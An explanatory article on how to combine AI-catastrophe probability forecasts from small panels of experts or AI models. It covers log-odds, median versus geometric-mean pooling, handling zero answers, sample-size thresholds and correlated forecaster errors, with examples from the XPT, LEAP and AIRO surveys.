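# Combining AI Risk Forecasts from Very Few Experts: Sample Thresholds, Extremizing, Shrinkage and Hierarchical Models

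## Whose forecasts about AI risk are combined, and how few are there?

A forecast of AI risk is the probability someone assigns to a harmful event, such as AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050, or to the arrival of an AI capability that might lead to such an event. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they ask people who know the field, and recently AI models too, for forecasts and combine these into one number. The people or models form a *panel*, and the formula for combining their forecasts is a *pooling rule*. A common pooling rule is the median, the middle forecast when all are sorted from lowest to highest.

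A combined forecast of AI risk may be based on several hundred answers, or thirty, or five. With only five, one person with an unusual view can change the result a lot. An analyst in that position can decline to publish the result, pull it toward the answers to related questions, push it further from 50%, or take a plain average. Which of these makes sense depends on who answered and what the forecast is for.

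### Probability, odds and log-odds

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, over many forecasts, about three in a hundred of the events they give a 3% chance actually happen. Forecasts of a catastrophe that is decades away and can happen only once can't be checked this way in time to be useful.

Most methods for combining forecasts do not work on the probability itself. They work on its *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For 3% and 9%:

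- 3%: odds = 0.03/0.97 = 0.0309, about 1 to 32; log-odds = ln(0.0309) = −3.48
- 9%: odds = 0.09/0.91 = 0.0989, about 1 to 10; log-odds = ln(0.0989) = −2.31

An even chance has log-odds of 0, and events more likely than not have positive log-odds. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1+e^(−x)). The two values above differ by 1.16, so the odds of the second event are e^1.16, or about 3.2, times those of the first.

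The main reason to use log-odds is that for rare events, the ratio between probabilities matters more than the difference. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 expert forecasters, the median expert thought that AI systems reaching certain performance levels would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. That would make the epidemic five times as likely, while an equal rise of 1.2 percentage points from 50% to 51.2% hardly matters. In log-odds, the first rise is 1.62 and the second is 0.05.

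Taking log-odds also spreads out forecasts of rare events more evenly, since as probabilities they cluster near zero with a long tail above. Any log-odds value converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so adjusting an estimate on this scale can never push it below zero. However, a forecast of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a small positive number. The choice of number matters in a group of five, where replacing one zero with 0.001% instead of 0.1% lowers the average log-odds by 0.92 and divides the combined odds by 2.5.

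### Three panels

One research group, the Forecasting Research Institute, designed the three panels whose numbers come up most in what follows.

The oldest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. A little over half of its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in short-run forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts. They worked through 59 questions, first alone and then in teams, writing out their reasons and revising their forecasts. Nobody in 2022 could score a forecast about 2100, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

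The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Thirty AI experts gave a median probability of 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and 29 gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. The medians of the 88 superforecasters were 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved much, although each had months to persuade the other. More discussion would probably not have closed the gap, so the answer depends heavily on which group one asks.

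Some of the tournament's questions drew far fewer than thirty experts. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives estimates of 1% for superforecasters and 9% for AI experts. The 9% is the median of five people's answers. The median for the dozen or so experts of all fields who answered was 3%. On a set of other AI questions, 5 to 7 AI experts answered, compared with 14 to 19 experts of all kinds. Because so few AI experts answered, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* presents the larger group's forecasts, although the additional experts knew less about AI.

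The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger. It has run surveys roughly monthly since June 2025, and its organisers plan to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the catastrophe question, with nearly the same definition as in the XPT. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

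In the same survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's probability for 2050 is 1% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 5% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Part of the disagreement about catastrophe therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

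The newest panel consists entirely of AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. It takes the four highest-scoring models on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family, and reports the median of their forecasts. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources by itself before giving its probabilities, and the exercise runs again every week. The first members were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

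In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the four models' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with answers ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four answers is the midpoint of the middle two, the three models other than Opus 5 must each have answered at least 4.5%. The case for listening to such a panel rests on ForecastBench, which tests AI models and superforecasters on the same questions. An AI model drew level with the superforecasters there in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the results as parity, not a lead. However, ForecastBench can only score questions that have already resolved, and the question of a catastrophe by 2050 is far from resolving.

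| Panel | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP, mid-2026 | experts, from a panel of over 300 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 4 AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

*Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.*

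The first and third rows don't support the conclusion that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because the two panels were different. The thirty people in the XPT were specialists in AI, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy staff, and very few people are likely to have sat on both panels.

### Why so few people answer

Few people qualify as experts, and most of those who do don't take part. LEAP's organisers listed 4,013 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and by late 2025 only 280 of them, about 7%, had finished a survey. Referrals from colleagues brought in others. Although the organisers pay experts $2,000 a year for full participation, the number of completed expert surveys fell by 23% between the first round and the second. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports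 a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the study.

Answering also takes a long time. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a single LEAP survey of five or six questions. The XPT had ten times as many questions, and its organisers assigned each participant about fifteen to concentrate on. This probably explains much of why only five of thirty AI experts answered a question directly about AI.

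Analysts then divide their samples into smaller groups. LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Only 20 of the industry employees work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so any estimate of what staff at those firms expect rests on 20 answers. Ten of the 339 are among the 200 most cited authors in AI. The Delphi study had 272 experts, but each rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

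Testing several wordings of a question divides the sample again. Splitting a panel of 68 economists among three versions leaves about 23 answers for each. Researchers still have good reason to test wordings, because in surveys of the public connected with the XPT, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one presentation and about 1 in 15 million under another.

Quantitative risk models, which break a harm into steps and put a number on each, demand the most expert time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. For a cyberattack, SaferAI estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the probability that each stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage a success does. It first estimates these quantities without AI. It then asks experts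 how the quantities would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

A model of this kind often has tens of parameters. For each parameter at each difficulty level, every expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. With twenty parameters and five difficulty levels, that makes 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 numbers per expert. The experts then discuss their answers and go through a second round. One risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and, say, malware. Errors also compound, because the chance that an attack gets through all its stages is the product of the chances at each stage. For an attack with five stages, raising the estimate for each stage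 from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance from 3.1% to 7.8%.

Modellers can avoid some of this multiplication by mapping the links between events in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. But the network needs even more numbers, because an event that depends on four others, each of which may or may not happen, can require sixteen probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated values from specialists among the obstacles to such networks.

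SaferAI addresses the shortage of experts by using a language model in their place. Murray and colleagues wrote profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, had a model answer in the role of each, and took the simple average. The results closely tracked those of one of two human groups. However, the simulated experts were much more pessimistic than the human experts about how useful AI would be to attackers, at least for AI models that had solved the whole benchmark. Five roles played by one model are also a weaker sample than five people, however varied the profiles.

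### Describing opinion and estimating the event

A pooled forecast can estimate either what a population of experts thinks or how likely the event is. If every AI expert answered the survey, we would know their median forecast exactly, but it could still be a poor estimate of the event's probability.

Describing expert opinion and forecasting call for different treatment of the same answers. Among the people LEAP invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, compared with 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight so that the panel would resemble the list of invitees. This is correct for describing opinion, but it would make the forecast worse if these respondents forecast AI better than their colleagues. In practice, the weights changed LEAP's results very little. Track records do not yet settle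 whom to trust, either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Some researchers state which aim they have. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030. They count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a far looser definition than the XPT's. They say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Murphy and colleagues give a similar warning about the combined distributions they draw from LEAP's answers. Those distributions show the full spread of expert views, but merging forecasts this way can produce a badly calibrated forecast even when every forecaster is well calibrated.

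Other panels suit only one of the aims. AIRO's 6% is useful only as an estimate of the event, because the views of language models as a population are not of interest in themselves. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. The worried camp put an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical camp at 0.12%. A median over all 22 would not describe any population, because it would depend on how many people the organisers had invited from each camp.

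The 9% from the five AI experts in the XPT can be used as a description of what AI experts believed in 2022 or as a forecast. As a description, its main weakness is the small sample, and fifty more answers from typical AI experts would have fixed most of that. As a forecast, it could also be wrong because AI experts in 2022 may have shared a bias, which asking fifty more of them would not have corrected.

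## How much does the choice of average matter in a small group?

The 9% from five AI experts in the XPT is a median, like most of the figures quoted so far. Other pooling rules would probably have given different numbers from the same five answers. The choice makes little difference for mid-range forecasts. Forecasts of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40% have a median of 25%, and the other common averages all fall between 23% and 25%. But forecasts of rare catastrophes often differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand, and then the choice of rule can change the result more than tenfold.

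### Four averages of the same five answers

Take n forecasts p₁, …, pₙ of one event. Four pooling rules are in common use:

- Arithmetic mean: add up the probabilities and divide by n.
- Median: the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even.
- Trimmed mean: drop a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts, then take the arithmetic mean of the rest. With five forecasts, this usually means dropping one at each end.
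- Geometric mean of odds: convert the forecasts to odds o₁, …, oₙ, multiply these together and take the nth root, o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Then convert back with p = o/(1+o). Averaging the log-odds gives the same result.

Some analysts take the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds. The two methods give nearly the same result for rare events, but when forecasters disagree, averaging probabilities this way gives a pooled chance that the event happens and a pooled chance that it doesn't that add up to less than 100%.

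Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The table shows the four averages and how each changes when one expert gives a different answer.

| Pooling rule | Original answers | Highest is 10%, not 30% | Middle is 3%, not 1% | Lowest is 0.1%, not 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.2% | 3.2% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
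| Median | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.47% | 0.36% | 0.58% | 1.2% |

*An invented example. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers.*

The arithmetic mean is about 15 times the geometric mean of odds. The most worried expert's forecast makes up 83% of the sum behind the arithmetic mean, so the mean is close to that forecast divided by five. The least worried expert could lower their forecast from one in 100,000 to one in a billion and the mean would still be 7.22%.

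The geometric mean of odds depends most on the least worried expert, whose log-odds of −11.5 are far from the middle expert's −4.6. Trimming removes the most and least worried experts, but the 5% answer then accounts for 82% of the sum of the remaining forecasts.

The median looks the steadiest of the four averages only while the same five people answer. It becomes 0.55% if the most worried expert drops out and 3% if the least worried does. With four people, the analyst also has to choose whether to take the midpoint in probabilities or in log-odds. If the middle expert drops out, the midpoint of 0.1% and 5% is 2.55% in probabilities but 0.72% in log-odds. This choice hardly matters for AIRO's four AI models, whose middle two answers for 2050 were close together.

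### The same gap in real surveys

The XPT's forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were even further apart than the invented ones. Of 163 participants, seven answered exactly zero, and among the other 156, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. One way to compare averages is to convert each forecast into a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. The arithmetic mean of these yearly risks is 0.120%, the median 0.0129% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%, which compound over the 78 years to about 9%, 1% and 0.4%. The highest yearly average is about 22 times the lowest. That ratio is 12 for extinction from any cause and 179 for extinction from natural causes other than disease.

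The gap between these averages comes from the spread of opinion, not from a small sample, since each covers more than 150 people. If forecasters' log-odds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the event is rare, the arithmetic mean is roughly e^(σ²/2) times the geometric mean of odds, which is 1.6 times for σ = 1 and 7.4 times for σ = 2. Under that distribution, the geometric mean of odds would also equal the median. In the XPT it was less than half the median, because some participants gave extremely low answers, the lowest about one in 100 billion.

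A large survey of AI researchers shows a similar gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that included a question on the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers to that question as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. These figures are now three years old.

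Even a median of over a thousand answers can be fragile, because people answer in round numbers. On that question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On a variant about humans being unable to control AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. A four-percentage-point difference in that share was therefore enough to double the median.

Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both of their surveys had a median in the 40–60% bracket and a mean of 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean and median are closer in these newer surveys because, when typical answers are this high, a few extreme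 ones can't be many times larger. Both surveys drew people with a particular interest in the subject, so neither shows that AI researchers have become more worried since 2023.

Averages of dates can be much further off, because a date has no upper limit. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data. Some researchers had estimated the number of years until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. Adamczewski uses the median for his headline estimate, partly because it gives the same curve whether taken over probabilities or years. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the arithmetic mean of probabilities.

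### Answers of exactly zero

If one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a pooled forecast of 0% whatever the other experts answer, because the product of the odds is zero. Likewise, a single answer of 100% makes the pooled forecast 100%. The arithmetic mean and the median don't have this problem.

An analyst who still wants to use the geometric mean can drop the zeros, as the XPT comparison above does. But that removes the most sceptical people, and six of the seven zeros for AI extinction came from superforecasters. The other option is to raise every answer below some floor to that floor, which is a form of *winsorizing*. Suppose the least worried of the five invented experts had answered 0% instead of 0.001%. Dropping that answer gives a geometric mean of 2.1%. A floor of 0.1% gives 1.2%, a floor of 0.001% gives 0.47%, and a floor of one in 100 million gives 0.12%. These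 results differ by up to a factor of 18, and the five answers give no basis for choosing among them.

In the 2023 survey, so many of the researchers' fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1 in any given year that Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean without limiting how extreme the probabilities could be. He tried several limits, and the geometric mean roughly matched the arithmetic mean when he raised all probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowered all those above 90% to 90%. He considers that an extreme level of distrust, since the survey itself had asked some respondents about the 10% and 90% points.

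### How well do five answers pin down a median?

Suppose an analyst draws five people at random from a large population of experts and wants to know the population's median forecast. Each person has an even chance of falling below that median, so all five fall below it with probability 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, and all five fall above it with the same probability. Otherwise the median lies between the lowest and highest of the five forecasts, so their range covers it with probability 1 − 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 94%. The probability is 87.5% for four people and 75% for three. These figures don't depend on how the forecasts are distributed.

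The 94% coverage is of limited use because the range is so wide, from 0.001% to 30% in the invented example. The range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest is narrower, 0.1% to 5%, but it covers the population median only 62.5% of the time. With thirty people, the range from the tenth-lowest answer to the tenth-highest covers it about 96% of the time, which is much better, although those two answers can still be far apart.

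Grace and colleagues quote 95% intervals for the XPT's medians. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the actual answers to see how much the median moves. For AI extinction, the AI experts' median was 3%, with an interval of 0.49% to 10%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. So even a sample of 29 AI experts left the median view of such experts uncertain by a factor of about 20.

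All of this assumes that the experts are a random sample, but those who answer a survey are not. Only 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat. If researchers who share his view decline more often than others, the survey's median is too high.

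The survey's organisers answer this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Their invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are unlikely to have taken part because they worried about AI risk. This is good evidence that the 5% did not come from enthusiasts, though it doesn't show what the 85% who did not respond think.

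A panel of five is too small to split into useful subgroups, so it allows no such checks. One missing sceptic would also matter more. Adding a sixth invented expert with an answer below 0.1% would cut the median from 1% to 0.55%. If the five experts work together or have read the same reports, their answers will also tend to be too close together, and their range will have less than a 94% chance of covering the population median.

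### Geometric or arithmetic mean?

The median avoids the worst effects of extreme answers, but it discards most of the information in a small panel. People who want to use all the answers disagree about whether to take the geometric mean of the odds or the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that the arithmetic mean hardly reacts to confident low forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, one expert answers 10% and another 1%, which gives an arithmetic mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of 3.2%. If the second expert answers 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. If the second expert has strong evidence of safety, the pooled forecast should reflect it. But as Adamczewski notes, this is a good reason to use the geometric mean only if one can take extreme forecasts at face value. If the second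 expert is overconfident, the geometric mean gives that mistake a lot of influence.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are combined. Suppose two experts at 1% and 10% both learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies each expert's odds by ten, taking them to 9.2% and 52.6%. The geometric mean of their odds is then equivalent to a probability of 25.1%, and multiplying the old geometric mean by ten gives the same figure. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 30.9% if the experts update before averaging and 36.8% if the average is updated instead.

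On the other hand, arithmetic means add up correctly across the parts of a risk. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe through misuse and a 9% chance of one through accident, another expert thinks the reverse, and the two routes can't both happen. Both experts put the total at 10%. The arithmetic means are 5% and 5%, which add up to 10%, but the geometric means of odds give 3.1% each, which add up to only 6.1%. This is a drawback of the geometric mean for anyone who splits AI risk into sources and pools each one separately.

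The strongest objections to the geometric mean concern the decisions it leads to. If one surveyor puts the chance of a house collapsing tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in ten trillion, the geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which would make it fine to stay. Most people would sensibly leave. A defender can reply that two well-calibrated surveyors would almost never disagree this much, and that one who gave such a tiny number would need overwhelming evidence. However, specialists sometimes report whatever tiny number their model produces, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

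These examples reflect a disagreement about where the forecasts come from. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who has heard 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 5.5%, the arithmetic mean. Supporters of the geometric mean accept this for forecasts that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, but prefer the geometric mean when each forecaster has weighed all the considerations, including the possibility of being wrong. Each forecast is then more like a noisy measurement of the same quantity, and averaging log-odds makes sense if the errors on that scale are about as large in both directions. On resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean scored a little better than the arithmetic mean, but most of those questions had dozens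 of forecasters.

The choice can matter a lot for AI risk. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration gave forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. If only one camp is right about how AI will develop, and we can't tell which, 10% is the better estimate. If both camps' forecasts already account for the chance that they are wrong, the case for 1.7% is stronger.

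The right average also depends on what is being calculated. Suppose two experts, equally likely to be right, put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%. The chance that it fails this year is 5.05%. If that rate held every year, the institution would last about 20 years on average. But the experts' forecasts imply average lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, and the mean of those is 505. The yearly risk doesn't stay at 5.05%, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower forecast. For the same reason, compounding the XPT's mean yearly risk, which gives 9%, overstates the mean of participants' own forecasts for the whole period. Averaging the forecasts for 2100 directly is a better way to estimate the risk by 2100.

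## Is there a minimum number of experts?

No pooling rule makes five answers as informative as fifty, so some analysts set a *sample threshold* and report a group's result only if at least that many people answered. Thresholds and recommended panel sizes range from about five to thirty. The higher numbers mostly come from surveys that describe a population, and the lower ones from advice on forecasting.

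### Thresholds in use

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) publishes many percentages, such as the share of adults with hearing difficulties, often in tables with no room for error margins. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rule that decides which of them are reliable enough to print. Its main steps are:

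- Suppress the percentage if fewer than 30 people answered, or if the effective sample size is below 30. The effective sample size is smaller than the headcount when respondents resemble one another, as neighbours often do.
- Otherwise, calculate a 95% confidence interval by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Suppress the percentage if the interval is 30 or more percentage points wide.
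- If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, suppress the percentage if the width is more than 130% of the percentage itself.

In the agency's tables, NCHS replaces a suppressed percentage with an asterisk.

Thirty answers are often too few under this rule. If fifteen of thirty AI experts answer yes to a question, the interval runs from 31% to 69%, and the NCHS would suppress the result. A figure near 50% needs about fifty answers to meet the rule. If three of five experts answer yes, the interval runs from 15% to 95%.

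The XPT's medians are not percentages of respondents, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to them. But a plain minimum of thirty would have allowed the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe, which had 30 responses, and ruled out their median for extinction, which had 29. The NCHS lets analysts who review estimates one by one print an unreliable figure if they justify it and add a footnote.

Metaculus also withholds early results, but for a set time rather than until a set number of people have answered. According to its FAQ, nobody can see the community forecast for a while after a question opens, because the first few answers might bias later ones.

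On some questions with few AI experts, the XPT's analysts merged them with the tournament's other experts, a compromise between publishing a small group's answer and withholding it. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, about two-thirds of the merged group specialised in AI or in existential risk generally, and about one-third in other fields.

Merging the AI experts with the other experts gives a larger sample, but of a different population. On the question about Nick Bostrom and artificial general intelligence, it lowers the median from 9%, the figure for the five AI experts alone, to 3%. The 3% poorly describes what AI experts thought. Whether it is a better forecast depends on how accurate the other experts were and how much their errors overlapped with the AI experts' errors.

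### Recommended panel sizes

The usual advice for Delphi studies is to recruit five to twenty experts, as Gene Rowe and George Wright recommended in their 2001 guidelines. There is little evidence for these numbers. Early experiments compared Delphi groups of three to eleven people and found no consistent relationship between size and accuracy. A later experiment on structured groups found that group size affected how likely people were to change their answers, but not how much the changes improved the answers.

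The psychologist Robin Hogarth calculated a narrower range in 1978. He showed that averaging the opinions of 8 to 12 experts comes close to the best attainable accuracy in a wide range of conditions, unless the correlation between their opinions is low (below about 0.3). Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, also found diminishing returns to extra experts when they averaged people's estimates of statistical correlations.

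The table shows how the Brier score of the Metaculus community median changed as more people answered, on 163 questions that eventually drew between 32 and 90 forecasters. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better.

| Forecasters so far | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.236 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.179 |

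About two-thirds of the improvement had come by the eighth forecaster, but later forecasters also had more news to go on, so the table probably overstates the benefit of adding forecasters. Comparisons between questions are also inconclusive. Across 626 questions, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the 95% interval included zero.

A third analysis drew random subsets of forecasters from questions that at least 150 people had answered. Accuracy kept improving as the subsets grew, but by less and less. Scores varied a lot between small subsets, and this variation fell steeply up to about thirty forecasters and little after that. So a panel of ten is nearly as accurate on average as a panel of thirty, but more likely to be unusually bad. All of these questions were about the near future.

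### The effective number of experts

Extra forecasters help less and less partly because their errors overlap. Suppose each of n experts gives a forecast in log-odds, and call its distance from the best possible forecast the expert's error. Assume that each error has mean zero and variance v, and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

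Var(average) = [n·v + n(n−1)·ρ·v] / n² = v·[1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent experts would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of experts*, the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the panel:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 5 experts | 30 experts | Upper limit |
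|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Effective number of experts for panels of different sizes.*

A correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance of each expert's error is common to the whole panel. Averaging more experts shrinks the other 70% but does not reduce the common part. If a single expert's error has a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, their odds are typically off by a factor of about 7.4. The average of five such experts is off by a factor of 3.8, the average of thirty by 3.1, and the average of an unlimited number by 3.0, so most of the benefit comes from going from one expert to five.

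Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used a general model in which the sources' errors follow a joint distribution, usually a multivariate normal. They found that a set of dependent sources gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision "tend to be remarkably low". As sources are added, the value of the combined information can level off well below the value of knowing the truth. Better weighting can't raise this limit when all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, because equal weights are already optimal.

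The formula comes from survey sampling. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, trace it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on design effects, the same idea the NCHS uses to calculate effective sample size. If we applied the agency's minimum effective sample size of 30 to forecasters, no panel with a correlation above about 0.03 could pass, however many people joined.

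The standard for forecasting an event would be the wrong one for a survey of opinion, where an error is the distance between one respondent's view and the typical view. In a random sample these distances are independent, so thirty experts count as thirty observations. When the same thirty forecast the event, their errors may be so correlated that they count as only three independent forecasters.

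The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration for AI risk. Measuring the actual correlation requires many resolved questions. The spread of answers to a single question isn't enough, because five experts who share a large mistake can still disagree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The correlation could well be higher among AI experts who have read the same few reports.

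The same algebra shows when merging the XPT's groups would have improved the forecast. Suppose five AI experts and seven others are averaged in log-odds, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two people's errors. If the seven are as accurate as the AI experts, merging cuts the variance of the average by about a fifth. If their errors are typically about 18% larger, merging makes no difference, and if they are larger still, it makes the forecast worse. Merging is more useful when the seven make different mistakes from the AI experts. If the correlation between an AI expert and one of the seven is only 0.1, merging helps until the seven have errors about 47% larger.

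### Panels of AI models

Adding AI models to a panel costs little, but the models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be more correlated than people's. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, although the models came from three companies. At that correlation, the three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. The result barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

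The 0.77 is probably too high for use in the formula. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1, and two models forecasting the same question share the outcome. If two models' forecasts varied around 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points, independently of each other and of what happens, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.92 on questions where half the events happen. For the same reason, the comparison with 0.1 to 0.3 for people holds only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way. The three models are also old, and they answered without searching the web.

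More recent models still resemble one another. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models the same evidence on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then scored every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from their own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

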